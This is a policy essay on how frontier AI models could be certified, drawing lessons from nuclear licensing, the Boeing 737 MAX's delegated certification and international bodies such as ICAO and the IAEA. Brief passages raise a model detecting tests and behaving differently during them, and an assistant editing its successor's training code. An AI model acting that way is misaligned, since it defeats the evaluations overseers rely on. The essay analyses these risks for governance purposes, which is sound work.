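In November 2026 the NRC narrowed the role of the safety committee that had doubted Fermi 1. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026) reports that the committee would concentrate on "novel or noteworthy" issues and lose its power to make rule recommendations that must be answered within 90 days. The change takes effect in February 2027 unless the NRC receives significant objections. The committee's chairman, Greg Halnon, said the rule reflected its mission.

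New rules limit contested hearings to 18, 12 or 6 months, depending on complexity. Hearings will start, and may end, before NRC staff finish their technical review, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC sets six-month limit for some contested hearings* (2026). Opponents of a reactor may therefore have to make their case without seeing the staff's final analysis. The NRC says the standards for getting a licence haven't changed. Their wording hasn't, but less time, fewer experts and a new aim can all change how the agency applies them.

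The order also calls for strict limits on when the NRC may demand design changes after construction begins. These limits protect companies from the kind of arbitrary demands that GAO described, but they also weaken the argument for step-by-step licensing, because Brennan allowed the regulator to postpone its full safety judgement on the understanding that it would be free to make that judgement later.

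### Fixed rules and open standards

Lawyers distinguish rules, which settle most of a question in advance, from standards, which leave more of it to whoever decides the case. "Drive below 55 miles an hour" is a rule, and "drive safely" is a standard. With a rule, everyone knows what to expect and there is little room for favouritism. But a driver can be reckless in fog at 54, and the right speed may change when cars improve. Under a standard, police and judges can take fog and better cars into account, but this works only if they are competent and fair.

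Nuclear regulation shows that a fixed rule isn't always stricter than a flexible standard. The NRC has long required plants to keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable". The executive order directs it to reconsider this standard and consider fixed limits. Suppose the limit is 10 units and a plant releases 3, but could cheaply reduce that to 1. The existing standard would require the reduction, but a fixed limit alone would not.

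Rules also become outdated as technology changes. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, doesn't want to force new reactors into frameworks that no longer suit them, according to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul, Bundling Decades of Modernization Into One*. Computing thresholds for AI can become outdated too, and a developer can try to stay just below one. A law that covered "dangerous models" instead of using a threshold would prevent this, but the certifier would then decide which models the law covers.

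Most proposals for judging AI use open standards, though fixed rules could settle part of what they leave open:

| Phrase | What someone still has to decide | A rule that could help |
|---|---|---|
| "Adequate" safeguards, in the FRONTIER Act | What a model's benefits are worth, and how likely a catastrophe is | No internal use while a required monitor is off |
| "Acceptable" risk, in the EU code of practice | How much risk a developer may impose on other people | Developers must publish their limit before testing starts |
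| "Sufficiently minimize" risk, in OpenAI's framework | How much risk may remain | Outside evaluators get at least 20 business days |

Unlike nuclear law, the FRONTIER Act counts a model's benefits in its favour. This leaves it open to the problem in the Fermi example, because once the developer has paid for training, the model's benefits look larger compared with its remaining costs. Congress could adopt the two tiers from the 1987 decision. Every model would have to meet a minimum level of safety regardless of its value, and the certifier would weigh costs and benefits only for safeguards beyond that.

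The minimum would still need a definition, and the certifier should not be able to change it quietly. Anthropic has rewritten its policy several times, but readers can at least see what changed in each new version. When a regulator reinterprets "adequate" one case at a time, readers may have no new text to compare. A law could require the certifier to publish its current interpretation, with examples of models that passed and failed, and to explain any later departure from it before approving another model.

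## The Boeing 737 MAX and certification by the manufacturer's own staff

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, lets manufacturers' employees do much of the certifying on its behalf, an arrangement called delegation. Amodei prefers aviation regulation as a model for AI, and delegation would suit any government that has far fewer specialists than the developers it oversees. But delegation also played a part in the certification failure behind two crashes of new Boeing 737 MAX aircraft, which killed 346 people within five months in 2018 and 2019.

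### How Boeing employees came to act for the FAA

Federal law lets the FAA delegate the examination, testing and inspection required for a certificate to qualified private people. The FAA has done so for decades, and in 2005 it gave manufacturers more authority over the work. At Boeing, employees known as authorised representatives decide on the FAA's behalf whether a design meets its rules. If Boeing redesigns a fuel valve, for example, its engineers test the valve and write up the results, and a representative uses them to decide whether the valve complies. The FAA supervises the representatives and can keep the most important decisions for itself, but Boeing pays their salaries.

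After the crashes, the FAA asked a team from NASA, nine foreign aviation authorities and its own staff to examine how it had certified the MAX's flight controls. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) reports that about 1,500 people worked in Boeing's delegated unit, while the FAA office that oversaw them had 45, of whom 24 were engineers. The office had two technical staff for each Boeing aircraft programme, both to supervise the unit and to make the decisions the FAA had not delegated.

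The FAA began by delegating about 40% of the MAX's certification plans, which set out how Boeing would show that each part of the aircraft met the rules. It delegated more as the project went on, including the safety documents for the software that later contributed to both crashes.

### MCAS on its way through certification

The MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and mounted in a different position, and they tended to push the nose up in some conditions. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose back down by moving a surface on the tail. MCAS used only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle at which the wing meets the air.

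Relying on a single sensor is risky. Suppose a sensor gives a false reading once in 100,000 flights and a fleet makes 1,000 flights a day. MCAS would then misfire about every 100 days. If it needed false readings from two independent sensors, it would misfire about once in 27,000 years.

The fullest history of MCAS is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). In November 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to a false activation in a simulator and found the result "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. At least four authorised representatives knew about the test. No rule required them to tell the FAA, and the committee found no evidence that any of them did.

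In June 2013 Boeing employees agreed to describe MCAS as an addition to an older system. According to the minutes, calling it a new function might have "a greater certification and training impact". An authorised representative agreed. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training for MAX pilots. Southwest had ordered 200 aircraft and had an option on 191 more.

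Boeing first designed MCAS for certain high-speed turns. In March 2016, two senior Boeing managers approved a redesign that let it move the tail surface further at low speed. Hours later, Boeing asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' operations manual, and the FAA agreed. The FAA officials who approved the removal learned of the redesign only after the first crash. The committee couldn't establish whether Boeing had coordinated the redesign approval and the removal request.

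Boeing did not repeat its analysis of possible failures after it redesigned MCAS. Some of the documents it gave the FAA still described the earlier version, and the description of the system was scattered across several of them. The FAA received only a summary of the hazard assessment, too late to influence the design. The details, including important assumptions, stayed in Boeing's internal papers.

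Boeing employees came close to identifying the danger. In 2015 one representative asked whether a single faulty sensor could mislead MCAS. After a test flight in June 2016, another representative raised concerns about faulty readings, and an engineer asked whether it was a safety problem for MCAS to activate repeatedly. A colleague thought it was not, except that a pilot fighting MCAS might "over time find themselves in a large mistrim", with the tail surface far out of position.

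This is roughly what happened on 29 October 2018, when a sensor on Lion Air flight 610 gave false readings after take-off from Jakarta. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times while the pilots tried to counter it amid a confusing set of alarms. All 189 people on board died. Before certification, Boeing had not tested in a simulator how pilots would handle the combination of failures and warnings that could accompany a false activation.

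### The decision to keep the MAX flying

Within days of the crash, the FAA issued an emergency directive telling pilots how to respond to a similar fault. A draft of the directive had mentioned MCAS, but FAA staff deleted the reference. In December 2018 the agency estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could have 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, killing more than 2,900 people. The FAA let the MAX keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software.

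If the fleet flew for 30 years and the crashes were spread evenly, there would be one every two years, or about a one-in-five chance of a crash in any five months. An estimate for just those first months would have been lower, because the fleet was still small and pilots had new instructions. But the FAA was accepting a risk to people who didn't know about it, to avoid the certain cost of grounding a popular aircraft.

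On 10 March 2019 a false sensor reading triggered MCAS four times on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, and all 157 people on board died. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after China, the European Union and Canada had done so. FAA officials said they had lacked the data to act earlier.

Drug reviewers often fear approving a bad drug more than rejecting a good one. The FAA probably had the opposite incentive once it had approved the MAX, because grounding the plane would have meant admitting a possible mistake and disrupting airlines around the world.

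### Expertise and independence

The three main investigations agree on many of the facts but emphasise different causes. The House committee blamed Boeing for concealing information and the FAA for "grossly insufficient oversight", which it attributed to regulatory capture. The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, and Republican members called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. The Joint Authorities Technical Review gave more weight to staffing, outdated guidance and poor communication. The Transportation Department inspector general's February 2021 report, *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but that weaknesses in it had led to "a significant misunderstanding" of MCAS. It also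 found that the FAA didn't fully understand Boeing's safety assessments until after the first crash.

Some of the failures came from a lack of expertise and others from a lack of independence, and the remedies differ:

| What went wrong | Main weakness | What might have helped |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing and the FAA expected pilots to react faster than they did | Expertise | More specialists in how people respond to alarms |
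| Boeing's chief project engineer approved the redesign without knowing that MCAS used one sensor | Expertise | One document describing the whole system |
| Boeing staff played down MCAS as a new function | Independence | A legal duty to disclose it |
| Representatives didn't pass on the 10-second test | Independence | Protected, direct contact with the FAA |
| FAA managers sided with Boeing against their own experts on other safety issues | Independence | Published reasons for overruling staff |

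The lack of independence probably did more damage. By mid-2016 people at Boeing had separately noticed the slow reaction, the single sensor and the repeated activation. An outsider who had learned all three could have seen the danger without knowing more about aircraft than Boeing did. The Joint Authorities Technical Review believed that FAA involvement in certifying MCAS would probably have led to a safer design. But an office with two technical staff per programme might have missed the problem even if it had every document, and an inexperienced regulator depends more on the manufacturer to tell it where to look.

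### Pressure on the representatives

In November 2016, a few months before the FAA certified the MAX, Boeing surveyed its authorised representatives. Of those who answered, 39% perceived "undue pressure" and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. A whistleblower later gave the results to the House committee. The survey doesn't show how often pressure changed a decision, but people who are afraid to report it may also be afraid to report a design flaw.

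Boeing's procedures made reporting harder. A representative with a concern had to try to resolve it inside the delegated unit before involving the FAA's experts. Representatives could contact the FAA directly about narrow technical questions, but then had to give the unit a summary of the conversation.

The FAA knew about the conflict of interest before it certified the MAX. In a 2015 settlement covering 13 investigations into Boeing, it required Boeing to agree that the top two people in the delegated unit "will not advocate" for the company. Boeing paid $12 million and would owe up to $24 million more if it broke the terms. The initial payment was about 0.015% of the over $80 billion in gross profit Boeing made during the years when most of the violations occurred.

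The FAA's own staff had similar complaints. In a draft survey from February 2020 by the MITRE Corporation, a nonprofit research organisation, 49% of respondents thought that the agency would not address safety concerns, 43% thought it delegated too much, and 34% gave fear of retribution as a reason why colleagues didn't report problems. The survey took place after the crashes, which may have made staff more critical, but the results suggest that moving work from Boeing to the FAA wouldn't by itself have made the work independent.

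### The case for delegation

Boeing's engineers know its aircraft better than anyone else. According to View from the Wing's *FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power To Declare New 737 MAX*, the FAA has roughly 400 certification engineers, while Boeing has 40,000 to 45,000 engineers. If the FAA checked everything itself, it would need many more people and would have to hire most of them from manufacturers. Otherwise, new aircraft would wait years for certification. Such delays would lead to some deaths, since new designs often include safety improvements.

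Most aviation authorities delegate certification work, and the Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that extensive delegation doesn't make flying less safe as long as the regulator stays closely involved. In the five years before its report, the world averaged one fatal airliner crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights. U.S. airlines had had one passenger death in more than 10 years.

This record is strong evidence that a system with delegation can be very safe, but weaker evidence that delegation helps, because pilot training, maintenance, air traffic control and accident investigation also contribute to safety.

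### The 2020 law and the return of Boeing's powers

Congress kept delegation but changed its terms in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about any system that can change an aircraft's path without a pilot's command, and about how that system can fail. Before the FAA delegates a decision about a critical system, it must check the assumptions about how pilots will react. The FAA must also approve each representative individually, and supervisors may not interfere with representatives' work.

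These rules closely match what went wrong with MCAS, but Boeing still employs the representatives. Two months after the law passed, the DOT Inspector General was not convinced that the FAA could identify future high-risk problems in Boeing's delegated unit, and made 14 recommendations. The FAA accepted all of them.

An aircraft's design needs one certificate, and each finished aircraft needs another, confirming that it matches the design and is safe to fly. The FAA also stopped letting Boeing issue the second kind, for the MAX in November 2019 and for the 787 in February 2022, the latter because of production defects. Officials tried to return this power in August 2023. According to View from the Wing, the inspector general found that they had no objective criteria and had relied on only three inspections for the 787. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight, which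 halted the plan.

The next attempt was more careful, with Boeing and the FAA issuing certificates in alternate weeks from September 2025. FAA (2026) announced in July that both had reported comparable findings about production quality over eight months. On 20 July 2026, Boeing regained the power to issue certificates for all new MAX and 787 aircraft, though the FAA still inspects and audits production.

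Alternating weeks between company and government inspectors is an easy way to check whether the company's are more lenient. Boeing knew that the FAA was comparing the two, which limits the method. It also can't detect a flaw in the design. Both aircraft that crashed had MCAS because the approved design included it, so an honest inspector could have found that they matched the design.

### What aviation has that AI lacks

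The MAX was the twelfth aircraft derived from the 737, which the FAA first certified in 1967, so most of the questions about its parts were familiar. Some aviation authorities decide what to check themselves by asking how critical a feature is, how new it is, and whether similar features have caused trouble before. A regulator that applied this test to a frontier model would delegate almost none of the judgement about alignment to the developer, because alignment is critical and each generation may fail in new ways.

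Aircraft parts also can't detect that they are being tested. The simulator revealed the danger of MCAS in 2012, and the FAA could have acted if someone had passed on the result. If an AI model detects tests and behaves differently during them, the regulator might miss a danger even if the developer's staff report every result honestly.

Plane crashes are hard to hide, unlike damage to an AI company's safety research, and public investigators recover the flight recorders and publish their findings. When the FAA lost confidence in Boeing, it could send its own inspectors. A government with too few AI evaluators would have to halt a developer's work or keep trusting the developer's staff. Even a trial in which the developer and regulator took turns certifying models would be difficult, because at one release every two months, each would certify only two models in eight months. Boeing and the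 FAA could compare hundreds of aircraft in that time.

The internal overseers at AI companies don't have the legal position of Boeing's representatives either, since they act only for the company. A law could make some of them answerable to a regulator, protect them from dismissal, and give them the right to speak to the regulator privately. This would help most when the developer's staff already know about a problem.

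The original safety analysis of MCAS covered a version with less authority than the one Boeing put into service. The same problem can arise with AI, because developers often expand what a model can do after testing it, through further training or new tools and access. A certifier could tie each approval to a particular version with stated powers. A developer would then need a new approval before letting an approved assistant edit its successor's training code.

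## International bodies as certifiers

A national regulator can delay only the developers within its reach. If developers abroad keep scaling in the meantime, the delay may mainly change which country builds the next frontier model. An international certifier would hold developers in many countries to the same or similar requirements before they could scale further. No body has this power yet, and the three main designs differ on whether the certifier should assess governments, computing hardware or individual training runs.

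### How long one country can wait

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) estimate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If both countries paused, they expect that developers elsewhere would probably take a couple of years to catch up. MIRI is a nonprofit that regards superhuman AI built with present methods as a threat to human survival.

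On those figures, an American regulator that held models back for a year could give Chinese developers the lead for the second half of that year. They might take longer to pull ahead, because copying a leader is easier than overtaking one. But the fear of losing the lead could be enough to make Congress loosen the certification requirement or never create it.

National certification would be worth having even without an international body, because most leading developers are American and stopping even some misaligned models reduces the total risk. An international certifier would mainly let governments check that developers elsewhere face similar limits, which would make it easier for them to restrain their own. It would not improve alignment tests, and it would have to hire from the same small pool of evaluators.

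### Certifying governments instead of models

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify states and leave companies to national regulators, an approach called jurisdictional certification. Suppose a Canadian developer wants to train a large model. It applies to a Canadian regulator, which examines the plan and grants or refuses a licence. The international organisation checks that Canadian law meets the agreed minimum standards and that the regulator can enforce them, but does not need to examine the model itself.

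One version of those standards would require three kinds of licence. A developer would need one licence to operate at all and another for each model above a computing threshold, for example 10^24 operations. Large data centres would need the third, and would have to refuse service to unlicensed developers.

Certified states would ban imports of goods made with AI from states that refused to take part or lost their certificates, and could also stop selling them advanced chips. Trade sanctions often fail because each government hopes that others will bear the cost of imposing them. Trager and colleagues suggest writing the sanctions into the standards, so that a state must adopt them in its own law to keep its certificate. A government would then have to act to avoid enforcing them. However, if one very large market left, other states might follow.

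Nobody at the international level would decide whether a particular model was aligned well enough, so a well-organised regulator with poor judgement could pass the audit. To reduce this risk, the organisation could examine results as well as laws. The Financial Action Task Force does this when it assesses states against 11 outcomes for stopping money laundering and terrorist financing. However, there is no agreement on what counts as a good result for alignment.

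The proposal also leaves out AI that a state builds under its direct authority for military or intelligence purposes. A government could therefore avoid the standards by moving its most ambitious training run into a defence programme.

### What aviation audits achieve

The proposal borrows heavily from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency with 193 member states. ICAO audits each state's oversight of aviation rather than certifying aircraft or airlines itself. It checks areas including the state's laws, its licensing and whether it resolves safety problems, and publishes how well the state complies with international standards.

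ICAO can't ground anyone, so it relies mostly on national governments to enforce its standards. The FAA checks for itself whether other countries meet them, and if a country doesn't, it can bar that country's airlines from operating in the United States. China recognises foreign flight crew licences only if they meet ICAO's minimum. A country that does poorly in an audit can also get help. After ICAO found a serious safety concern in Kyrgyzstan in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States worked with ICAO staff to train people there, and the country resolved the problem.

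The number of accidents the audits have prevented is hard to estimate, because airlines, airports and national regulators do most of the direct safety work. Trager and colleagues cite a 2022 study that found treaties with trade provisions were much more likely to achieve their aims. That finding at least supports tying standards to market access.

An audit of a state's aviation oversight can miss flaws in the aircraft that the state certifies, as the Boeing 737 MAX shows. The United States had one of the world's most experienced aviation regulators, but an audit of its laws and staff would not have revealed that MCAS, the plane's automated flight-control software, depended on one sensor.

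The threat of losing market access may also be weaker in AI than in aviation. Officials can see an airline's planes when they land, but customs officers can't easily tell which model helped to design a car. A developer that used its best model only to build the next one would have nothing to export. Losing access to chips would hurt it more, unless its country made its own chips.

### Inspectors on the atomic pattern

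Another proposal is an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). OpenAI's leaders suggested one in 2023, and the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, supported the idea, according to *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023).

The IAEA's inspectors check that states don't divert nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons. They visit facilities, measure the material and compare the results with what the state has declared. The agency also publishes safety standards and offers expert reviews, but it does not certify that a reactor is safe to run, and national regulators issue the licences. An AI agency that copied the IAEA's inspections would count chips and check that each large training run matched what the developer had declared. It could show that a developer had trained only the models it had declared, but not that those models were aligned.

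The most powerful states face the lightest nuclear inspections. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the International Atomic Energy Agency has to verify the declarations only of states without nuclear weapons. An AI agency that exempted the United States and China, the states that most need inspecting, would miss most frontier models.

Iraq hid a nuclear weapons programme from inspectors of the International Atomic Energy Agency, who learned its extent only after the Gulf War of 1991. The agency then began to use information from national intelligence services, and reassured those services by limiting which staff could see the information and punishing leaks. An AI agency would probably need similar help from intelligence services to find secret data centres.

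The International Atomic Energy Agency can act slowly even when it has evidence, as it did with Iran. In November 2003 its director general reported that Iran had concealed nuclear activities for years and breached its obligations. The agency's 35-member board did not formally find Iran in non-compliance until September 2005, when it voted 22 to 1, with 12 states, including Russia and China, abstaining. The board reported Iran to the UN Security Council in February 2006, and the Council imposed its first sanctions that December.

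Iran suspended much of its enrichment work for part of the three years between the report and the sanctions, while it negotiated with Britain, France and Germany. But many new AI models would appear during a similar delay, and sanctions would be even harder to impose, since the United States and China can each veto them in the Security Council and would presumably protect their own developers.

Nuclear inspections have still been useful. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 parties, and Scher and colleagues note that experts generally credit it with limiting the number of nuclear states. India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons without joining it, and North Korea did so after leaving. Scher and colleagues think the world could not survive even one country building superintelligence outside an agreement, so they want a much stricter one.

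### A treaty that forbids large training runs

Their draft treaty would ban any training run above 10^24 operations, a tenth of the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, took about three times the treaty's limit. People could keep using existing models, but developers could retrain them only within a lower limit.

Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need permission, while smaller runs would not. The developer would show its training code and data to a new technical body. Inspectors from the United States and China would then visit the site to check that the run would use only approved methods. Both countries' inspectors would have to approve the run in writing before it started, and either could refuse or demand changes. If monitoring later revealed worrying behaviour, the technical body could pause the run.

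Each state would have to move its AI chips into declared facilities within 120 days, to stop developers from training in secret. The rule would exempt groups of chips with no more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to complete a training run of 10^22 operations, and therefore about two years to complete one of 10^24.

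Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that, as training methods improve, the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, after four years a training run of 10^24 operations would achieve what takes 81 times as much computation today. They would therefore also ban research that makes general AI more capable or efficient, and verify the ban through interviews, whistleblowers and auditors placed inside high-risk organisations. These measures are much more intrusive than inspecting data centres, and small groups with ordinary computers might still escape notice.

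States outside the treaty would lose access to AI chips and could face economic sanctions. If these measures failed, members could escalate to other ways of disrupting a dangerous project. Doing so against a nuclear-armed state would carry a serious risk of war.

The treaty would not have anyone certify frontier models, because Scher and colleagues believe that nobody yet knows how to align advanced AI, "including regulators or an international standards body". Members would make the main judgement about alignment when deciding whether to lift the ban. The suggested conditions for lifting it include a research field with years of success in solving alignment problems and a consensus that its methods work. The United States and China would have to agree that these conditions had been met, so the two governments would in effect be interpreting what "adequately aligned" means.

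People who put the risk of extinction near 10%, a figure Scher and colleagues attribute to many experts, may accept decades of delay, while those who expect alignment to prove manageable would consider such a delay very long and unjustified. Scher and colleagues concede that their plan would give up benefits of AI, could expose secrets and could help authoritarian governments. They also concede that the political will for it doesn't exist. They therefore suggest introducing it in stages, starting with transparency between governments.

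### What wider reach would cost

| | Certification of states | Inspectorate on the atomic pattern | MIRI's draft treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who judges | The organisation judges states, and national regulators judge models | Inspectors report to a board of states | American and Chinese inspectors, and a technical body under both governments |
| What they inspect | Laws and how well states enforce them | Chips, data centres and declared training runs | Chips, training code and data, and research |
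| What happens to a refuser | Loss of markets and chips | Referral to the Security Council | Loss of chips, sanctions and possible disruption |
| What happens if governments deadlock | Standards go out of date | No sanctions follow | The training run does not start |

The last row matters because a veto can block either enforcement or approval. In the Security Council, an American veto would protect an American developer that had broken the rules, which could lead to wrongful approval. Under MIRI's draft, a Chinese inspector could block a harmless American medical model until Washington eased its chip controls, which would be wrongful delay. Each government could retaliate in the same way, which might discourage both from abusing the power.

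The draft deals sensibly with slow negotiations by letting the head of the technical body tighten a limit immediately in an emergency. The change would lapse after 30 days unless both governments approved it. A certifier with many members would need a similar emergency power, since the IAEA's board took almost two years to make one finding about Iran.

Secrecy is harder to deal with. MIRI's draft bars inspectors from taking data or storage devices out of a training facility, but they can still remember ideas they see there. Trager and colleagues report that some states are believed to have used the IAEA to learn nuclear secrets. Leaving inspection to national regulators reduces this danger but also hides facts that the international body needs. For example, if a developer secretly found a way to train models with a tenth of the usual computation, a limit of 10^24 operations would allow models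 that used to require 10^25.

The designs also differ in who would take part in decisions. MIRI's council would begin with two members, although a misaligned model could harm people everywhere. The IAEA reserves ten board seats for the states most advanced in nuclear technology and fills the others from the rest of its membership. Trager and colleagues suggest something similar for AI. States without frontier developers would bear some of the risk and receive little of the profit, so they might be usefully cautious. They might also use their seats to bargain for access to the technology.

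An international certifier can prevent more risk than a stricter national one because it covers more developers, but only if its standards aren't too weak. Suppose American developers create 70% of the total risk from misaligned models. A strict American certifier that prevents half of that reduces the total by 35%. An international certifier that prevents 40% of the risk everywhere does slightly better, but if negotiators weaken its standards until it prevents only 30%, it does worse. Countries can avoid this choice by agreeing on an international minimum and keeping stricter rules at home, if the treaty allows it.

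### The position in December 2026

No international body can currently certify a frontier model or a state's oversight of one. The UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 experts summarise research for governments, but they can't inspect developers or prescribe policy. A network of government AI institutes, launched in 2024 by nine countries and the EU without China, runs joint tests and compares methods, but it has no authority over any release. "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter from AI company employees, can pressure companies and governments but gives nobody the power to decide.

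The United States and China could create a certifier, and their new dialogue is the closest they have come to discussing one. In September, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for warning each other about incidents. InfoCom noted that the White House had not said when the channel would start or which incidents it would cover. In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides also expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik. Exchanging practices would not oblige either government to test a model or accept the other's results.

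The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. China promised more cooperation on AI in its account of the meeting, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports no major breakthrough. Bessent said they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The agreement he described does not cover whether a developer may train a model.

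According to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), Trump also said in Shenzhen that the United States opposed global regulation that could constrain AI. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that China wants the UN to have a central role. The two governments therefore disagree about whether there should be global rules and who would write them. New American restrictions on chip sales, announced days before the meeting, have made agreement harder.

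Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected at most a system for reporting incidents, not joint governance of AI. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on which ones to share. He suggested that a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into websites in the other country. A reportable incident is much easier to define than adequate alignment, but the two governments have not yet announced even that definition.

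## Public control over technical certifiers: the National AI Charter proposal

Most designs so far leave specialists, company executives or officials to judge alignment. In October 2026 Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat from Washington State, proposed giving Congress a direct role. Under her National AI Charter Act, every AI company would need a federal charter to do business in the United States, and Congress itself would approve the charters of the largest companies. The proposal is a legislative framework and not yet a bill.

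### Who would decide what

The proposal would require companies worth $1 billion or more to get approval from Congress and smaller ones to apply to a new National AI Charter Authority, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). The leading frontier developers are all worth far more than $1 billion. The Authority would also oversee compliance and manage federal testing. Charter fees would fund the Authority, and a bipartisan council of state attorneys general would advise it.

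| Decision | Who would make it | What a bill would have to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Charter for a company worth $1 billion or more, renewed every ten years | Congress | Whether each charter needs its own Act, and so the president's signature |
| Charter for a smaller company, renewed every ten years | The Authority | Who appoints and dismisses its leaders |
| Release of a high-risk system | Federal officials, after tests in isolated government facilities | How safe is safe enough |
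| Emergency shutdown | Federal safety inspectors | How much evidence they need, and whether the company can appeal |

A charter covers a company rather than a specific model. At OpenAI's recent pace of one release every two months, a developer would release about 60 models between renewals. The closest thing to an alignment gate is therefore the federal approval of high-risk systems, which applies at release. It might not stop a developer from using an unapproved model to build another, though an inspector could order the unapproved model shut down.

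Each company's board would include a technical safety specialist, a union representative and a public-interest advocate. On a board of nine, the other six could outvote them. The three would be useful mainly for their access to information, since a director can ask to see a safety case before a training run starts. The union representative might not always favour caution, because many employees at frontier developers own shares.

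The framework doesn't define "AI company", so it's unclear whether a bank that builds its own fraud detector would need a charter. Its safety standard is also very broad. In The Capitol Forum's *AI Companies Should Need a Federal Charter to Operate* (2026), Jayapal writes that companies could not deploy models with catastrophic risks, including "any scenario" in which AI could escape human control or "facilitate crime". Read literally, this would ban almost every useful model, because a criminal could use any of them to write a convincing scam letter. Officials would have to interpret the ban more narrowly, so in practice their interpretation would set the standard.

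Jayapal models the charter partly on those of national banks, according to the Office of Congresswoman Pramila Jayapal's *Jayapal Introduces Legislative Framework Establishing National Charter System to Rein in AI* (2026). But a federal official, the Comptroller of the Currency, has issued those charters since the 1860s. The First and Second Banks of the United States are a closer precedent for charters that Congress votes on. In 1811 the renewal of the First Bank's charter failed by one vote in the House and by the vice-president's casting vote in the Senate. In 1832 President Andrew Jackson vetoed a new charter for the Second Bank, which became a central issue in his re-election campaign.

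A vote on renewal gives a company equally strong reasons to behave well and to lobby. It also lets a hostile majority punish a company for its politics. Between renewals, the government could revoke the charter of a company that broke its terms, a step that Common Dreams' *Under Jayapal Bill, Every AI Company Would Need a Public Charter* likens to a corporate death penalty. If hospitals and government departments relied on that company's models, officials might hesitate to revoke its charter, much as they hesitate to close a very large bank.

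### A choice of values inside a technical finding

Jayapal's proposal is easier to assess if we separate two judgements. The first is how much risk to accept, which is a choice of values. A person with a curable disease and a person who fears losing a job to AI may reasonably disagree about it without either making a technical mistake. The second is whether a model stays within a given limit, which is more of a technical matter that most voters and politicians are badly placed to judge.

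Deciding how much risk is acceptable is hard to separate in practice from judging whether a model meets that limit. Suppose Congress decides that no model may carry more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in a year. Testers' best estimate for model A is 1 in 20,000, but they think there is a 20% chance that the true figure is over the limit. Model A passes if the best estimate counts, but fails if Congress wanted 95% confidence that the risk is within the limit. Testing can't settle which rule is right. If Congress sets only the limit, the certifier will choose the required confidence, and with it much of the risk that the public bears. The nuclear regulators' "reasonable assurance" standard also left the required confidence open.

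Someone also has to decide what counts as a catastrophe and how to treat harms that nobody can estimate. These choices look technical because they appear in technical documents.

### Should a certifier be independent of politicians?

The usual argument for insulating experts is that politicians face elections before the consequences of their decisions arrive. A popular new model can help a president within weeks, while damage to safety research may take years to show. An official with a secure job can wait for better evidence and stays long enough to learn how models fail. Secure officials also give developers a standard that doesn't change after every election, which matters because a developer planning a training run a year ahead needs to know roughly what evidence the certifier will want.

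Insulation also has drawbacks. The certifier is unelected, and a bad one may be almost impossible to fire. Only a small group of people is qualified for the job, and many of them have worked at the same few companies and may share assumptions about how much the technology is worth. A panel of 12 such people could be scrupulously honest and still accept more risk than most of the public would.

A developer barred from releasing a model has lost money and can usually sue, but a person who fears that the model is misaligned will struggle to bring a case, because federal courts require a concrete injury that has happened or is imminent. Lawsuits therefore push a regulator towards approval more than towards refusal. Nuclear licensing offsets this somewhat by letting people who live near a proposed reactor contest its licence. The risk from a misaligned model isn't confined to one area, so Congress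 would have to choose someone to represent the public, perhaps an advocate with the right to challenge approvals.

The case for political control is therefore stronger for setting the limit on acceptable risk than for judging individual models, where there is more reason to insulate the decision from politics. Jayapal's framework nearly reverses this, because Congress would vote on individual companies while officials would probably have to work out what counts as an unacceptable risk.

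### The president's power to dismiss a certifier

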